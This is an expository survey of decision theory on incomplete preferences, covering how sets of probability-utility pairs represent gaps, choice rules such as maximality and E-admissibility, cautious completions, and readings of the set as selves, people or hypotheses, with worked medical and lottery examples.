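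Even when the gaps are confined to beliefs, a person can use the probabilities in different ways. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, assume that constant acts are all comparable but otherwise relax both completeness and transitivity. The resulting "generalised Bewley preferences" have one utility function and a collection of sets of probabilities. One act is at least as good as another when, for at least one of the sets, every probability in it gives the first act at least as high an expected utility. If the collection has only one set, this is Bewley's model. If each set contains a single probability, one favourable probability is enough, so the preferences are complete but may not be transitive. In that case, with p from 0.1 to 0.3, the bet on the gene would be exactly as good as both L(0.2) and L(0.25), although L(0.25) is better than L(0.2).

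### What the usual axioms guarantee

The conditions for excluding one source assume that some set of probability-utility pairs represents the preferences. Nau asks which axioms guarantee such a representation when there are finitely many states and outcomes.

His first five axioms require a preorder that satisfies independence and closed-graph continuity, with a best and a worst outcome that are not equally good. The argument with the preference cone then works as it did for lotteries, except that the cone now contains changes in the probability of each outcome in each state. It gives a closed convex set of state-dependent utilities. These axioms do not connect the utilities in one state with those in another, so M could be worth almost as much as B to carriers and almost nothing to everyone else. B could even be worse than W for carriers, as long as it is better overall.

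The sixth axiom is the usual state-independence axiom, stated for weak preference. If one constant lottery is weakly preferred to another within one event, it is also weakly preferred within every other event. The axiom doesn't apply if the first event is potentially null, which Nau defines as there being no x above 0 for which a bet on the event is at least as good as L(x).

Nau proves that this axiom guarantees at least one probability-utility pair in the set. To find one, let x be the largest number for which M is at least as good as L(x), which exists by continuity. By the sixth axiom, M is at least as good as L(x) in every state. Nau then adds the reverse ranking in every state, which makes M and L(x) equally good in each. He shows that this cannot cause a contradiction unless M was already at least as good as L(y) for some y above x, which the choice of x rules out. Repeating the step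 for every other outcome makes each outcome's value the same in all states.

This proof relies on weak preference. Using strict preference, Seidenfeld and colleagues could add M ≻ L(0.1) and L(0.4) ≻ M to the doctors' shared preferences and exclude both pairs. In Nau's framework, the closest substitute for the first addition is to make M at least as good as L(0.1 + ε) for some positive ε.

Suppose we choose L(0.11). By the sixth axiom, M must then be worth at least 0.11 for non-carriers as well as overall. Every mixture of the doctors' utilities that meets this condition values M at about 0.113 or more overall, so M must be worth at least 0.113 for non-carriers too. That raises the overall minimum to about 0.116, and repeating the step keeps raising it until only Young's pair remains. A similar upper limit on M's value leaves only Adams's pair, and imposing both limits makes the preferences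 incoherent.

### Why one pair is not enough

The example of the third doctor, Evans, showed that a set can contain agreeing pairs that are not enough on their own to represent the preferences. Requiring preferences to be the same in every state may not make each utility function the same in every state. Suppose two utility functions both assign the states equal probability. One values M at 0.1 for carriers and 0.4 for non-carriers, and the other reverses these values. Together they leave M and L(q) unranked for every q strictly between 0.1 and 0.4, for both carriers and non-carriers. The shared preferences are therefore identical in each state, although each function values M differently in the two states.

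Nau's sixth axiom excludes this example. Both functions value M at 0.25 overall, so M is exactly as good as L(0.25), and the axiom would require them to be equally good within each state too. But Nau gives another example that satisfies the axiom.

Suppose an illness has three types, and a drug D brings no relief for type 1, partial relief for type 2 and a full cure for type 3. A person considers each type at least 10% likely, and D at least as good as L(0.5). The person also considers D's advantage over L(0.5) large enough to make up for

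- getting M instead of L(0.9) if the illness is type 1, and
- getting L(0.1) instead of M if the illness is type 2.

We can express each of these judgements as a preference between two coin tosses. For type 1, the first toss is between D and an act that yields M for that type, and the second is between L(0.5) and an act that yields L(0.9) for that type. The acts that yield M and L(0.9) are identical to each other for all other types. The person considers the first toss at least as good as the second.

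Consider any probability-utility pair that agrees with these preferences. Let A be D's advantage over L(0.5), and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three types. Then

A = p₂m + p₃ − 0.5,

A ≥ p₁(0.9 − m), and A ≥ p₂(m − 0.1).

Since m is below 0.9, above 0.1, or both, at least one of the two lower limits on A is positive. Every agreeing pair must therefore give D a value above 0.5. Nau calculates that the lowest possible value is about 0.564, which occurs when the probabilities are 0.41, 0.10 and 0.49 and m is about 0.743.

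A state-dependent utility can give D a lower value with the same probabilities. If M is worth 0.9 for type 1 and 0.1 for type 2, the person loses nothing in either exchange, and D is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.49 = 0.5. So D and L(0.54) are unranked, even though every agreeing pair ranks D above L(0.54).

The sixth axiom cannot rule out this utility because it applies only when someone has ranked two constant lotteries within an event. Here the person compares M with L(0.9) and L(0.1) only in combination with D and L(0.5), and D's result varies with the type of illness.

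### The stronger axiom

Nau's stronger axiom covers such combinations. Let J and K be constant lotteries, and let f and g be acts with f ≽ g. Suppose this ranking still holds after we mix J into f and K into g with weight α, where J and K take effect only in event E and the added acts agree elsewhere. The axiom requires the ranking to hold as well if J and K take effect in another event F instead, with any weight β such that

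β/(1 − β) ≤ (α/(1 − α)) × (a/b).

Here a is a positive lower bound on the probability of E, and b is an upper bound on the probability of F. If J and K have all the weight, so that α = 1, then β can also be 1, and we recover the usual axiom.

The factor a/b ensures that the axiom never excludes an agreeing pair. The only difficult case is when J is worse than K. The loss from taking J is proportional to the probability of the event, which is at most b for F. Multiplying by a/b reduces the loss in F to at most what it would be in an event of probability a, and E is at least that likely. So for any pair where f's advantage makes up for the loss in E, it also makes up for the reduced loss in F.

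In the example, D's advantage makes up for getting M instead of L(0.9) if the illness is type 1. Type 1 has a probability of at least 0.1, and the preferences imply that type 2 has a probability of at most about 0.444. D's advantage must therefore also make up for the same exchange in type 2, scaled by 0.1/0.444 = 0.225. The state-dependent utility that values D at 0.5 doesn't meet this requirement. It values M at only 0.1 for type 2, so the scaled exchange loses 0.225 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.018, and D has no advantage to offset the loss. One round of such steps raises the lowest value of D from 0.5 to 0.54, and with further rounds it approaches 0.564.

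Nau proves that preferences satisfy the first five axioms and the stronger one exactly when the convex hull of some set of probability-utility pairs represents them. The pairs alone also represent the preferences, since averaging cannot change a unanimous ranking. If finitely many stated preferences imply the rest, we can skip the repeated rounds. We find all the state-dependent utilities that agree with the stated preferences, keep only those that are probability-utility pairs, and take the convex hull. If no pairs remain, the preferences are incoherent.

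Teddy Seidenfeld suggested another way to fill in the missing rankings. If adding a ranking would violate the axioms, we conclude that the opposite ranking holds. In the example, no agreeing pair allows L(0.54) to be at least as good as D, so D must be strictly better. One argument for this rule is that it seems odd for someone to choose L(0.54) over D when they could not coherently prefer it. Nau replies that once we drop completeness, a person may choose an option without preferring it to the alternatives. He thinks one could defend the rule as an extra axiom, but objects that we cannot test it separately from the others.

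### A simpler axiom and a quantum version

In *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*, Riella (2015) also starts from weak preference and finds a simpler axiom that can replace Nau's when there are finitely many outcomes. Suppose f ≽ g, and the ranking still holds after we mix a constant lottery J into f and another, K, into g with the same weight. The axiom requires the ranking to hold also when J and K take effect only in any given event. Nau's stronger axiom implies this one.

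Every probability-utility pair satisfies Riella's axiom, because limiting J and K to an event multiplies their effect by the event's probability. The result therefore lies between the comparison of f with g alone and the comparison with J and K in full, and both of these favour the first act.

To see why the axiom excludes other utilities, suppose the representing set has a corner v that is not a probability-utility pair. Then there are lotteries J and K such that v ranks J above K overall but K above J in some state. Because v is a corner, there are also acts f and g that have equal value under v, while every other function in the set ranks f higher. Mixing a little J into f and a little K into g produces two new acts. Functions close to v rank the first new act higher because they rank J above K overall, and the rest do so because they rank f above g by a large enough margin. But if J and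 K are mixed in only in the state where v ranks K above J, v ranks the second new act higher, which violates the axiom. So every corner must be a probability-utility pair, and the corners are enough to represent the preferences.

The same problem arises when the outcomes come from quantum theory. In *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation* (Duarte 2026), an act assigns to each state of the world an "effect", an operator that describes a possible measurement result. Each member of the representing set combines a probability distribution over states of the world with a density operator, which describes a quantum system and gives every effect a probability. Duarte distinguishes state-independence of the preferences from state-independence of each utility function, and notes that the second implies the first but the converse need not hold. The proof assumes the second.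 Nau and Riella achieve more in the classical case, because their axioms concern only preferences, which choices can at least partly reveal.

### Can preferences separate beliefs from values at all?

All these results assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. As we saw with Adams, preferences can't confirm this, because changing a state's utility scale affects them in the same way as changing its probability. For the same reason, a gap attributed to beliefs could instead be attributed to values.

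The person with Bewley's kind of preferences has a p that ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 and values M at 0.25. A second person is sure that p is 0.2 but cannot decide how much a cure matters for carriers compared with everyone else. This person's utility for B ranges from 0.5 for carriers and 1.125 for non-carriers at one extreme to 1.5 for carriers and 0.875 for non-carriers at the other. M is always worth a quarter as much as B. Multiplying by the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 gives B a value of 0.1 for carriers and 0.9 for non-carriers at the first extreme, and 0.3 and 0.7 at the second. The first person has the same values at p = 0.1 and p = 0.3, so the two people have the same preferences, including the same gaps. The second person can even rank all constant acts, which was the condition for having no gaps in values.

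Nau accepts the objection. He defines the probability of a state as the value of a bet on it, but the 2003 version of his paper warns against interpreting this as the decision-maker's "true" probability, because the definition arbitrarily assumes that the utilities of the best and worst outcomes don't vary between states. He adds that the classic definitions of Leonard Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann have the same defect. The difficulty therefore arises even when preferences are complete, but when they are incomplete we may also attribute gaps in beliefs to values, or the reverse.

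The convention of state-independent utilities, which Seidenfeld and colleagues adopt, is more reasonable in some cases than in others. If the states are the colours of a ball drawn from an urn, it is hard to see why a dollar would be worth more when the ball is red. But if carriers of the gene also tend to die young, a cure may well matter less or more to them. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) proposes separate measures of incompleteness in beliefs and in tastes. Any such measure that uses only preferences must give the two people in the example the same scores, so we can use it to locate the gaps in beliefs or tastes only if we have independent grounds for the convention.

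The objection affects some gaps more than others. Suppose someone cannot rank M against L(0.2) for carriers, with the results for everyone else held fixed. Changing the probability of the gene rescales both options by the same factor, so it cannot explain this gap. The gap must come from values, unless the states are too coarse and M involves a further uncertainty, such as an unlisted side effect. But no gap has to come from beliefs, because we can always fix one probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability and let the utilities vary with the state instead.

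## What does the set say about which option to choose?

Suppose the patient must take either M or L(0.5), which are incomparable. Every theorem so far starts from a ranking of pairs and produces utilities that recover it. None contains a rule for choosing between unranked options. Such a rule is a further assumption, and people with the same preferences can adopt different ones.

### Two rules for menus

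One rule allows any maximal option, meaning that the person doesn't strictly prefer any other option in the menu to it. A stricter rule allows only E-admissible options, which have the highest expected utility in the menu for at least one utility function in the set. Isaac Levi proposed the stricter rule for sets of probabilities, but it also works for sets of utilities.

We can compare the rules using the apple, the pear and the biscuit from the discussion of weak preference. Write r for the biscuit's value, and list the values in that order:

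u1 = (1, 0, r) and u2 = (0, 1, r).

If r is strictly between 0 and 1, u1 and u2 rank every pair in opposite orders, so all three options are maximal. A mixture with weight w on u1 and 1 − w on u2 assigns w to the apple, 1 − w to the pear and r to the biscuit. At least one of the fruits gets 0.5 or more, so the biscuit cannot be best under any mixture when r is below 0.5.

| Rule | Allowed when r = 0.4 | Allowed when r = 0.6 |
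|---|---|---|
| Maximal | all three | all three |
| Best for u1 or u2 | apple, pear | apple, pear |
| Best for some mixture of u1 and u2 | apple, pear | all three |

When r is 0.4, as it was earlier, a coin toss between the apple and the pear is strictly better than the biscuit. When r is 0.6, the biscuit is best for every mixture with w from 0.4 to 0.6, but not for u1 or u2. The biscuit is therefore E-admissible for the set of all mixtures of u1 and u2 but not for {u1, u2}, even though the two sets represent the same preferences by the uniqueness theorem.

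Evren gives a realistic example of the case where r is below 0.5. Klaus has to book a restaurant for a guest without knowing whether the guest prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another in vegetarian dishes, and a third serves both but less well. Tossing a coin to choose between the specialists is better than booking the third restaurant, whichever food the guest prefers. But if the toss selects the meat restaurant, Klaus is again unable to rank it against the third, so the argument for tossing holds only if he sticks to the result.

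### Menus that contain every mixture

If Klaus can use any random device, his menu effectively contains all mixtures of the restaurants. Evren proves that the two rules agree on such convex menus if a compact, convex set U of Aumann utilities represents the preferences on the strict reading, where p ≻ q requires every function in U to rank p higher. An option is then maximal exactly when it is best for some function in U.

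An option that is best for an Aumann utility is always maximal, as we saw earlier. For the converse, suppose p is maximal. For each option q in the menu, list q's advantage over p under every function in U. These lists form a convex set because the menu is convex, and none of them has all positive entries because p is maximal. A hyperplane therefore separates them from the lists whose entries are all positive, which gives non-negative weights under which no option has a positive total advantage over p. Since U is compact and convex, it contains the weighted average of its functions, and p is best for that average.

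With r = 0.6, the apple's advantages over the biscuit are (0.4, −0.6) and the pear's are (−0.6, 0.4). Both average −0.1 under equal weights, so the biscuit is best under that weighting. With r = 0.4, the advantages are (0.6, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.6), and the coin toss has advantages (0.1, 0.1), so it beats the biscuit under any weighting.

U, like the menu, has to be convex. Suppose the patient can choose M, L(0.5) or any mixture of them. Under both u1 and u2, the value of a fair coin toss between M and L(0.5) is halfway between their values, so the toss is best under neither function, although it is maximal. Using only u1 and u2 would allow the patient to choose M or L(0.5) but not to toss a coin between them, which is hard to justify when both results of the toss are acceptable. Adding the function that assigns M the value 0.5 makes the toss admissible.

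If a menu isn't convex, an option is best for some function in U exactly when it would still be maximal if we added every mixture of the menu's options. Yuval Heller proposed this as a standard for rational choice in 2012. Evren applies the same idea to games. We pick one utility function for each player, find the equilibria in which nobody randomises, and repeat this for every combination of functions. Together, these are exactly the non-random equilibria in which no player strictly prefers any other strategy, even a random one.

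### Why the 2004 sets can give the wrong options

The sets in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem follow the weak reading, and maximising each function in such a set separately can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the outcomes are an apple, a pear and nothing. Someone strictly prefers one lottery to another when it gives a higher chance of one fruit and no lower chance of the other. Let u1 be the chance of the apple and u2 the chance of the pear. These two functions and their mixtures represent the preferences.

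First, let the menu contain every lottery with at most a 0.4 chance of each fruit. Only the lottery with a 0.4 chance of each is maximal. But a lottery with a 0.4 chance of the apple and no chance of the pear has the same u1, so maximising u1 can pick an option that is not maximal.

If we drop u1 and u2 and keep only the mixtures that give both fruits positive weight, all of which are Aumann utilities, we can miss maximal options. Suppose the menu contains all lotteries whose chances a of the apple and b of the pear satisfy a² + b² ≤ 0.16. The lottery with a = 0.4 and b = 0 is maximal, because every other lottery in the menu has a lower chance of the apple. Yet we can raise b to 0.04 while lowering a by only about 0.002, and for smaller increases in b, the loss in a is an even smaller fraction of the gain. Any function that gives the pear positive weight therefore has a higher value at some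 other lottery in the menu. Of u1, u2 and their mixtures, only u1 is highest at the lottery with a = 0.4 and b = 0.

Evren constructs a single menu with both problems. In our example, it could be the first menu with the corner at (0.4, 0.4) rounded off. The lottery where the straight edge meets the curve is maximal, but u1 is the only utility it maximizes, and every other lottery on the edge maximizes u1 too. Aumann's Theorem B rules out the second problem if the menu consists of all mixtures of finitely many lotteries.

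When there are infinitely many outcomes, the second problem can affect much of the menu. In another of Evren's examples, the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the set contains every continuous utility function that gives outcome 0 the value 0, outcome 1 the value 1, and all others values between −2 and 2. Many lotteries are not maximal, because getting outcome 1 for certain is strictly better than any lottery with more than a 50% chance of outcome 0. A uniform draw from the whole range is maximal, because any other lottery takes probability away from some outcomes, and some function in the set gives those outcomes values close to 2 and gives lower values to whatever replaces them. But the uniform draw is best only for a constant function, and the set contains none.

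Under the weak reading, maximal options can also get arbitrarily close to an option that is not maximal. L(0.31), L(0.301) and L(0.3001) are each maximal in a menu with M, but L(0.3) is not, because M is strictly better. Under the strict reading, L(0.3) is maximal too, and Evren shows that this discontinuity never occurs when strict preferences are open.

An exact method for the weak reading works on any menu. We choose one Aumann utility, set a minimum value for each function in U, and maximise the Aumann utility among the options that meet all the minimums. We find every maximal option, and no others, by varying the minimums. To find a particular maximal option p, we set the minimums at p's values, which leaves only p and any options indifferent to it. With r = 0.4, minimums of 0.4 under both functions exclude the apple and the pear and leave the biscuit. Evren warns that these maximisation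 problems can be hard to solve, since each function in U adds a constraint.

### Choices from whole menus

So far we have derived choices from preferences between two options at a time. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane start from choices instead in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*. A choice function takes a menu and returns the admissible options. It is coherent if, for some set of probability-utility pairs, the admissible options in every menu are exactly those with the highest expected utility for at least one pair in the set. This is E-admissibility without requiring the set to be convex. The paper mainly treats people who are sure of their utilities but not of the probabilities.

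Choices from larger menus can reveal differences that pairwise preferences cannot. Suppose one person considers only 0.1 and 0.3 as probabilities for the gene, while another also considers every probability in between. They have the same utilities and rank every pair of acts alike. Both are then offered three options: L(0.2), a bet that gives B to carriers and W to non-carriers, and an act that gives L(0.25) to non-carriers and W to carriers.

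| Probability of the gene | L(0.2) | B for carriers only | L(0.25) for non-carriers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.175 |

L(0.2) is best only when the probability is exactly 0.2, where all three options tie, so it is inadmissible for the first person and admissible for the second. Seidenfeld and colleagues construct a menu like this for every probability distribution over finitely many states, so any two different sets of probabilities lead to different choices from some menu.

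A single boundary point can determine whether an option is E-admissible, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Their three-state example has a menu of a sure 0.2, a bet that pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise, and an act that pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. Two convex sets of probabilities differ only in whether they include the point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), where all three options are worth 0.2. The third option is E-admissible under the set that includes this point but not under the other, although both sets give the same pairwise preferences. Under a theorem by Peter Walley, maximality and E-admissibility agree on convex menus if the set of probabilities is closed and convex. The example shows that they can differ if the set is convex but not closed. Without the extra point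 the set is not closed, and the third option is maximal but not E-admissible even when the menu includes all mixtures.

### Should the set be convex?

Tossing a coin between M and L(0.5) seemed acceptable, which was a reason to include mixtures of u1 and u2. Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in which including mixtures of probabilities seems wrong. One medical expert thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a patient has an allergy and a 0.2 chance that the day will be sunny. A second expert puts these chances at 0.6 and 0.8. Both consider the allergy and the weather independent. Treatment T1 is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy and 0 otherwise, and T2 is the reverse. T3 is to use T1 if the day is cloudy and T2 if it is sunny, and it is worth 0.01 less than whichever treatment is used.

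| Probabilities | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Second expert | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Even mixture | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

T3 is not best under either expert's probabilities, but it is best under an even mixture of them. If the set is convex, paying to let the weather decide the treatment is therefore admissible, although both experts consider the weather irrelevant. Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using only the experts' own probabilities.

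The mixture makes the weather relevant because the second expert considers both sunshine and an allergy more likely than the first does. Under the even mixture, the chance of an allergy is 0.5 overall but 0.56 on a sunny day. If we are unsure which expert is right, sunshine is some evidence for the second, and using it is not obviously a mistake. If we only want to respect what the experts agree on, we should ignore the weather, since they agree that it doesn't matter. So whether to include mixtures depends on what the set is for. We can't decide this from pairwise preferences, because both sets rank every pair the same way.

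### Axioms for choice functions

The four axioms of Seidenfeld and colleagues parallel those of Anscombe and Aumann, but they concern menus. One menu counts as worse than another if none of the first menu's options is admissible when we merge the two.

- Adding options to a menu never makes a rejected option admissible, and neither does removing other rejected options.
- If one menu is worse than another, it stays worse when we mix the same option into everything in both, in the same proportion, and the converse also holds. In addition, an option that is inadmissible when all mixtures are available is inadmissible without them.
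- Suppose menus Bₙ converge to B, menus Aₙ converge to A, and each Bₙ is worse than Aₙ. Then any menu better than A is better than B, and any menu worse than B is worse than A.
- Suppose one act gives at least as high a chance of the better prize as another act in every state. If a menu contains both, removing the second never makes any other rejected option admissible. Replacing the second act with the first never does so either.

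Every coherent choice function satisfies these axioms. Conversely, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that any choice function satisfying the axioms has a representation, though its utilities may be only "almost" state-independent, as in their 1995 theorem. *Coherent Choice Functions, Desirability and Indifference*, by Van Camp, de Cooman and colleagues, modifies the axioms to connect them more closely with desirability (the approach based on acceptable gambles) and to define indifference for choice functions.

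The second axiom separates three rules. Suppose two bets pay 1 on opposite results, and each result has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The third option is a sure 0.4. All three options are maximal, but only the bets are E-admissible. A third rule, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility, selects the sure 0.4 because each bet could be worth as little as 0.25. Maximality violates the condition about mixtures, since a coin toss between the bets is worth 0.5 and would exclude the sure 0.4. The minimum rule violates independence. Levi's full theory considers worst cases only after discarding options that are not E-admissible, including the sure 0.4.

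The condition about mixtures is the more debatable half of the axiom. It requires someone who has no coin to reject the sure 0.4 because of a toss that is not on the menu. In its defence, Seidenfeld and colleagues cite David Pearce's theorem that if an option isn't best under any probability distribution, some mixture of the other options is better in every state. This is a strong argument if we can randomise, as we usually can, but it doesn't offer a better option to someone who can't.

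An argument from sure losses doesn't help us choose between the rules either. Schervish and colleagues call a gamble favourable if it is the only admissible option when the alternative is not to bet. They prove that under all three rules, no finite combination of favourable gambles loses money in every state.

### Filling the gaps with caution

A person could also complete the ranking and then choose the top-ranked option. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a decision-maker with two relations. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. The objective relation can have gaps, which come only from beliefs, as in Bewley's model. The subjective relation is complete and describes what the person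 eventually chooses.

Two conditions connect the objective and subjective relations. Consistency requires any objective preference to also be a subjective one. Caution requires that if an uncertain act is not objectively at least as good as a constant act, then the constant act is subjectively at least as good as the uncertain one. Gilboa and colleagues prove that these conditions, together with more standard axioms, imply that both relations can be represented with the same set of probabilities. The objective relation follows the unanimity formula, and the subjective relation ranks acts by their lowest expected utility across that set.

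To see why, take the bet on the gene, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.3. The bet is objectively at least as good as L(q) when q is at most 0.1, and consistency preserves this ranking. When q is higher, the bet is not objectively at least as good as L(q), so caution requires L(q) to be at least as good as the bet. The bet must therefore be exactly as good as L(0.1), and 0.1 is its lowest expected utility.

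The subjective relation does not fully satisfy independence. Suppose someone knows nothing about which of two states is true, and so treats act f, which pays 1 in the first state, as equally good as act g, which pays 1 in the second. If we mix f into both with weight one half, f stays the same, but g becomes a sure 0.5. The person can reasonably prefer the sure 0.5 to f. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require independence of the subjective relation only for mixtures with constant acts.

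They also acknowledge that caution is far more demanding than consistency. Caution ranks L(0.11) above a bet that might be worth 0.3. Without caution, the complete relation can take its minimum over only some of the probabilities. If it also satisfies full independence, it must use a single probability, and the objective preferences provide no grounds for picking one. Completing the ranking this way requires either choosing arbitrarily from the set or giving up full independence.

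### The lowest certainty equivalent

When the gaps come from values, sure sums of money can replace the constant acts. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start from an incomplete preference over lotteries on a bounded range of money that satisfies independence and closed-graph continuity and ranks larger sums above smaller ones. They define a cautious completion as a complete ranking that keeps every existing weak preference, matches each lottery with an equally good sure sum, and ranks a sure sum strictly above any lottery that was not at least as good under the original preference. Exactly one such completion exists, and it follows the earlier rule of ranking each lottery by the lowest of its certainty equivalents, or equally good sure sums.

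We saw in an example that rescaling a utility function does not affect this rule. The reason is that the certainty equivalent of a lottery p under a utility function v is the sum c for which v(c) = E_p(v). If we replace v with a·v + b, where a is positive, both sides of the equation change in the same way, so c stays the same. The lowest expected utility has no such protection. Compare a coin toss between 0 and 100 with a sure 30, when one function is the sum x itself and the other is a multiple of its square root:

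| Utility functions | Lowest expected utility: toss | Lowest expected utility: sure 30 | Lowest certainty equivalent: toss | Lowest certainty equivalent: sure 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and √x | 5 | 5.48 | 25 | 30 |
| x and 100√x | 50 | 30 | 25 | 30 |

By lowest expected utility, multiplying the square root by 100 makes the toss rank above the sure 30.

Each utility must be continuous and strictly increasing to give every lottery a single certainty equivalent. The function min(x, 50), for example, gives a lottery between 60 and 80 the same value as every sum from 50 upwards.

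The two rules still disagree when the scale is fixed so that 0 is worth 0 and 100 is worth 1. The toss is then worth 0.5 under both functions, while the sure 30 is worth 0.3 under one and about 0.55 under the other, so the toss ranks higher by lowest expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that even a sure outcome has several values in a model that Fabio Maccheroni studied in 2002. Their own rule applies caution only to risky options, because a sure sum is always its own certainty equivalent.

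Adding mixtures of u1 and u2 to the set doesn't change the cautious ranking either, although it mattered for E-admissibility. If c is the lower of a lottery's certainty equivalents under u1 and u2, both functions assign the lottery at least as much utility as c. Any weighted average of them does too, so the lottery's certainty equivalent under that average cannot be below c.

However, the completion can turn a strict preference into a tie. With the functions x and √x, a coin toss between 0 and 100 is strictly better than a sure 25 on the weak reading, because the two tie under √x and the toss has the higher expected utility under x. Each option's lowest certainty equivalent is 25, so the completion ranks them equally. Someone who follows the cautious ranking might choose the sure 25, which is not maximal, unless they use the original preferences to break ties.

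The completion also violates independence, in a way that matches the results of a well-known experiment. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the sure sum. More than half of the participants both took the sure sum and preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Independence rules out this combination, because the second pair of options comes from mixing each option in the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing.

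Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce this violation of independence with two utility functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8, ranking each lottery by the lower of its two certainty equivalents. For the 80% chance of 4,000, the lower value is about 2,904, from the first function, so the sure 3,000 ranks higher. For the other two lotteries, the second function gives the lower values, about 535 for the 20% chance of 4,000 and 530 for the 25% chance of 3,000, so the 20% chance of 4,000 ranks higher. The underlying incomplete preference satisfies independence and leaves both pairs unranked. The violation appears only when this cautious rule is used to rank them.

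*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) uses the same idea to explain loss aversion and the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Suppose someone's utility functions give a mug values ranging from 3 to 7 dollars. When buying, the worst case is that the mug is worth only 3 dollars, so a cautious buyer pays at most 3. When selling, the worst case is that it is worth 7, so a cautious owner asks for at least 7. At any price in between, the person neither buys nor sells.

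## Can the members of the set be read as separate selves, people or hypotheses?

The patient's u1 and u2 could describe two sides of one person, two relatives who must agree on a treatment, or a doctor's two guesses about what the patient really wants. The unanimity formula is the same in all three cases, but two relatives can bargain with each other, and a doctor can look for evidence about which guess is right. The difference has become important in AI safety, where researchers disagree about whether an AI agent with gaps in its preferences would behave like a committee, and whether the committee's members would make deals that close the gaps.

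### Selves

Evren proposes that a utility function should count as a possible self of the decision-maker if maximising it leads to a maximal option from every menu. The person could then behave as this self would without ever going against their own preferences. A function passes this test exactly when, whenever the person strictly prefers one lottery to another, it gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility.

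On the weak reading of unanimity, every Aumann utility passes, but u1 fails because it gives M and L(0.3) the same value. The full set U in the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok also contains constant functions, which would be selves with no preferences. Evren therefore compares that representation to a coalition of distinct individuals that prefers an option when no member ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. A member of a coalition can be neutral on a question that the others decide, so u1's tie is no longer a problem.

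Evren's and Gorno's representations consist entirely of possible selves. But the test for a possible self concerns only which behaviour would be consistent with the preferences. Infinitely many functions pass it for the patient, but that is no reason to think the patient's mind has infinitely many parts. A person may also choose a maximal option that none of their possible selves would choose, such as the biscuit worth 0.4 over the apple and the pear. Evren's match between selves and patterns of choice holds only for convex menus.

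### People

If everyone in a group maximises expected utility, their shared preferences follow the unanimity formula by definition. But we cannot infer who the people are from the preferences they share. A couple with the utilities u1 and u2 shares exactly the same preferences as a board of forty whose values for M are spread from 0.3 to 0.7. Nor can we tell whether a gap comes from disagreement between people or from one person's indecision. Danan and colleagues use this to extend their version of Harsanyi's theorem to infinitely many people. They replace the whole society with one artificial person whose set of utilities combines everyone's.

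Their theorem describes what society's utilities can look like when we do know the people. Suppose society finds p at least as good as q whenever every member does. Then, under a technical condition, each of society's utility functions has the form

θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + a constant,

where uᵢ is now a function from person i's set and the weights θᵢ are not negative. Society can have complete preferences even if every member has gaps, and it can have gaps even if no member does.

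The weight each person gets may depend on which utilities society uses. Suppose one person has complete preferences with utility v, and another has a set of utilities that runs from a to b. Society's set could run from ¾v + ¼a to ¼v + ¾b. The second person then has a quarter of the weight when society uses a for them, and three quarters when it uses b. In Danan and colleagues' example, we cannot describe society's set by choosing the weights and the utilities separately. So a person may have no single weight, even when we know everyone's preferences.

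If society has to respect only shared indifferences, its utility can even give positive weight to one of a person's utilities and negative weight to another. In another example, society's utility is v + 2a − b, where a and b are the second person's utilities. The two people are never both indifferent between two different lotteries, so the requirement rules nothing out.

Groups can also decide by rules other than unanimity. Hara and colleagues read each set of utilities in their collection as a coalition. One lottery is weakly preferred to another unless a coalition blocks it, which happens when all the coalition's members rank the other lottery higher. Majority voting among three people works this way, with each pair of voters as a coalition. If the voters rank three plans in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

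If the set of outcomes is compact, continuity and transitivity let us shrink every coalition to a single member, who then has a veto. If the preferences are continuous and complete but not transitive, any two coalitions must share a member, as any two pairs of the three voters do. If there are also no strict cycles, we can choose the coalitions so that one member belongs to all of them. That member ranks p above q whenever the group strictly prefers p, because some coalition must have blocked q. The vetoes in the unanimity formula thus reflect transitivity, and the same three people would have no individual vetoes if they voted by majority.

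### Hypotheses

Danan and colleagues mention two reasons to allow for gaps. People may be undecided, or they may have complete preferences that an observer has only partly identified. Suppose a doctor is treating an unconscious patient and knows only that M is worth between 0.3 and 0.7 to the patient. The doctor can be sure of a ranking exactly when it holds for every value in this range, so the unanimity formula applies again. In this case the gaps are in the doctor's knowledge, and the patient's own preferences may be complete.

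Uncertainty about a true utility usually comes with probabilities. If the doctor thinks that 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely values for M, and keeps W at 0 and B at 1 in both cases, M has an expected value of 0.5, so the doctor can rank it above L(0.45). The unanimity formula leaves that pair unranked. Incomplete preferences don't provide such probabilities. Even with probabilities, the doctor would have to choose a scale for each function, because the average depends on it.

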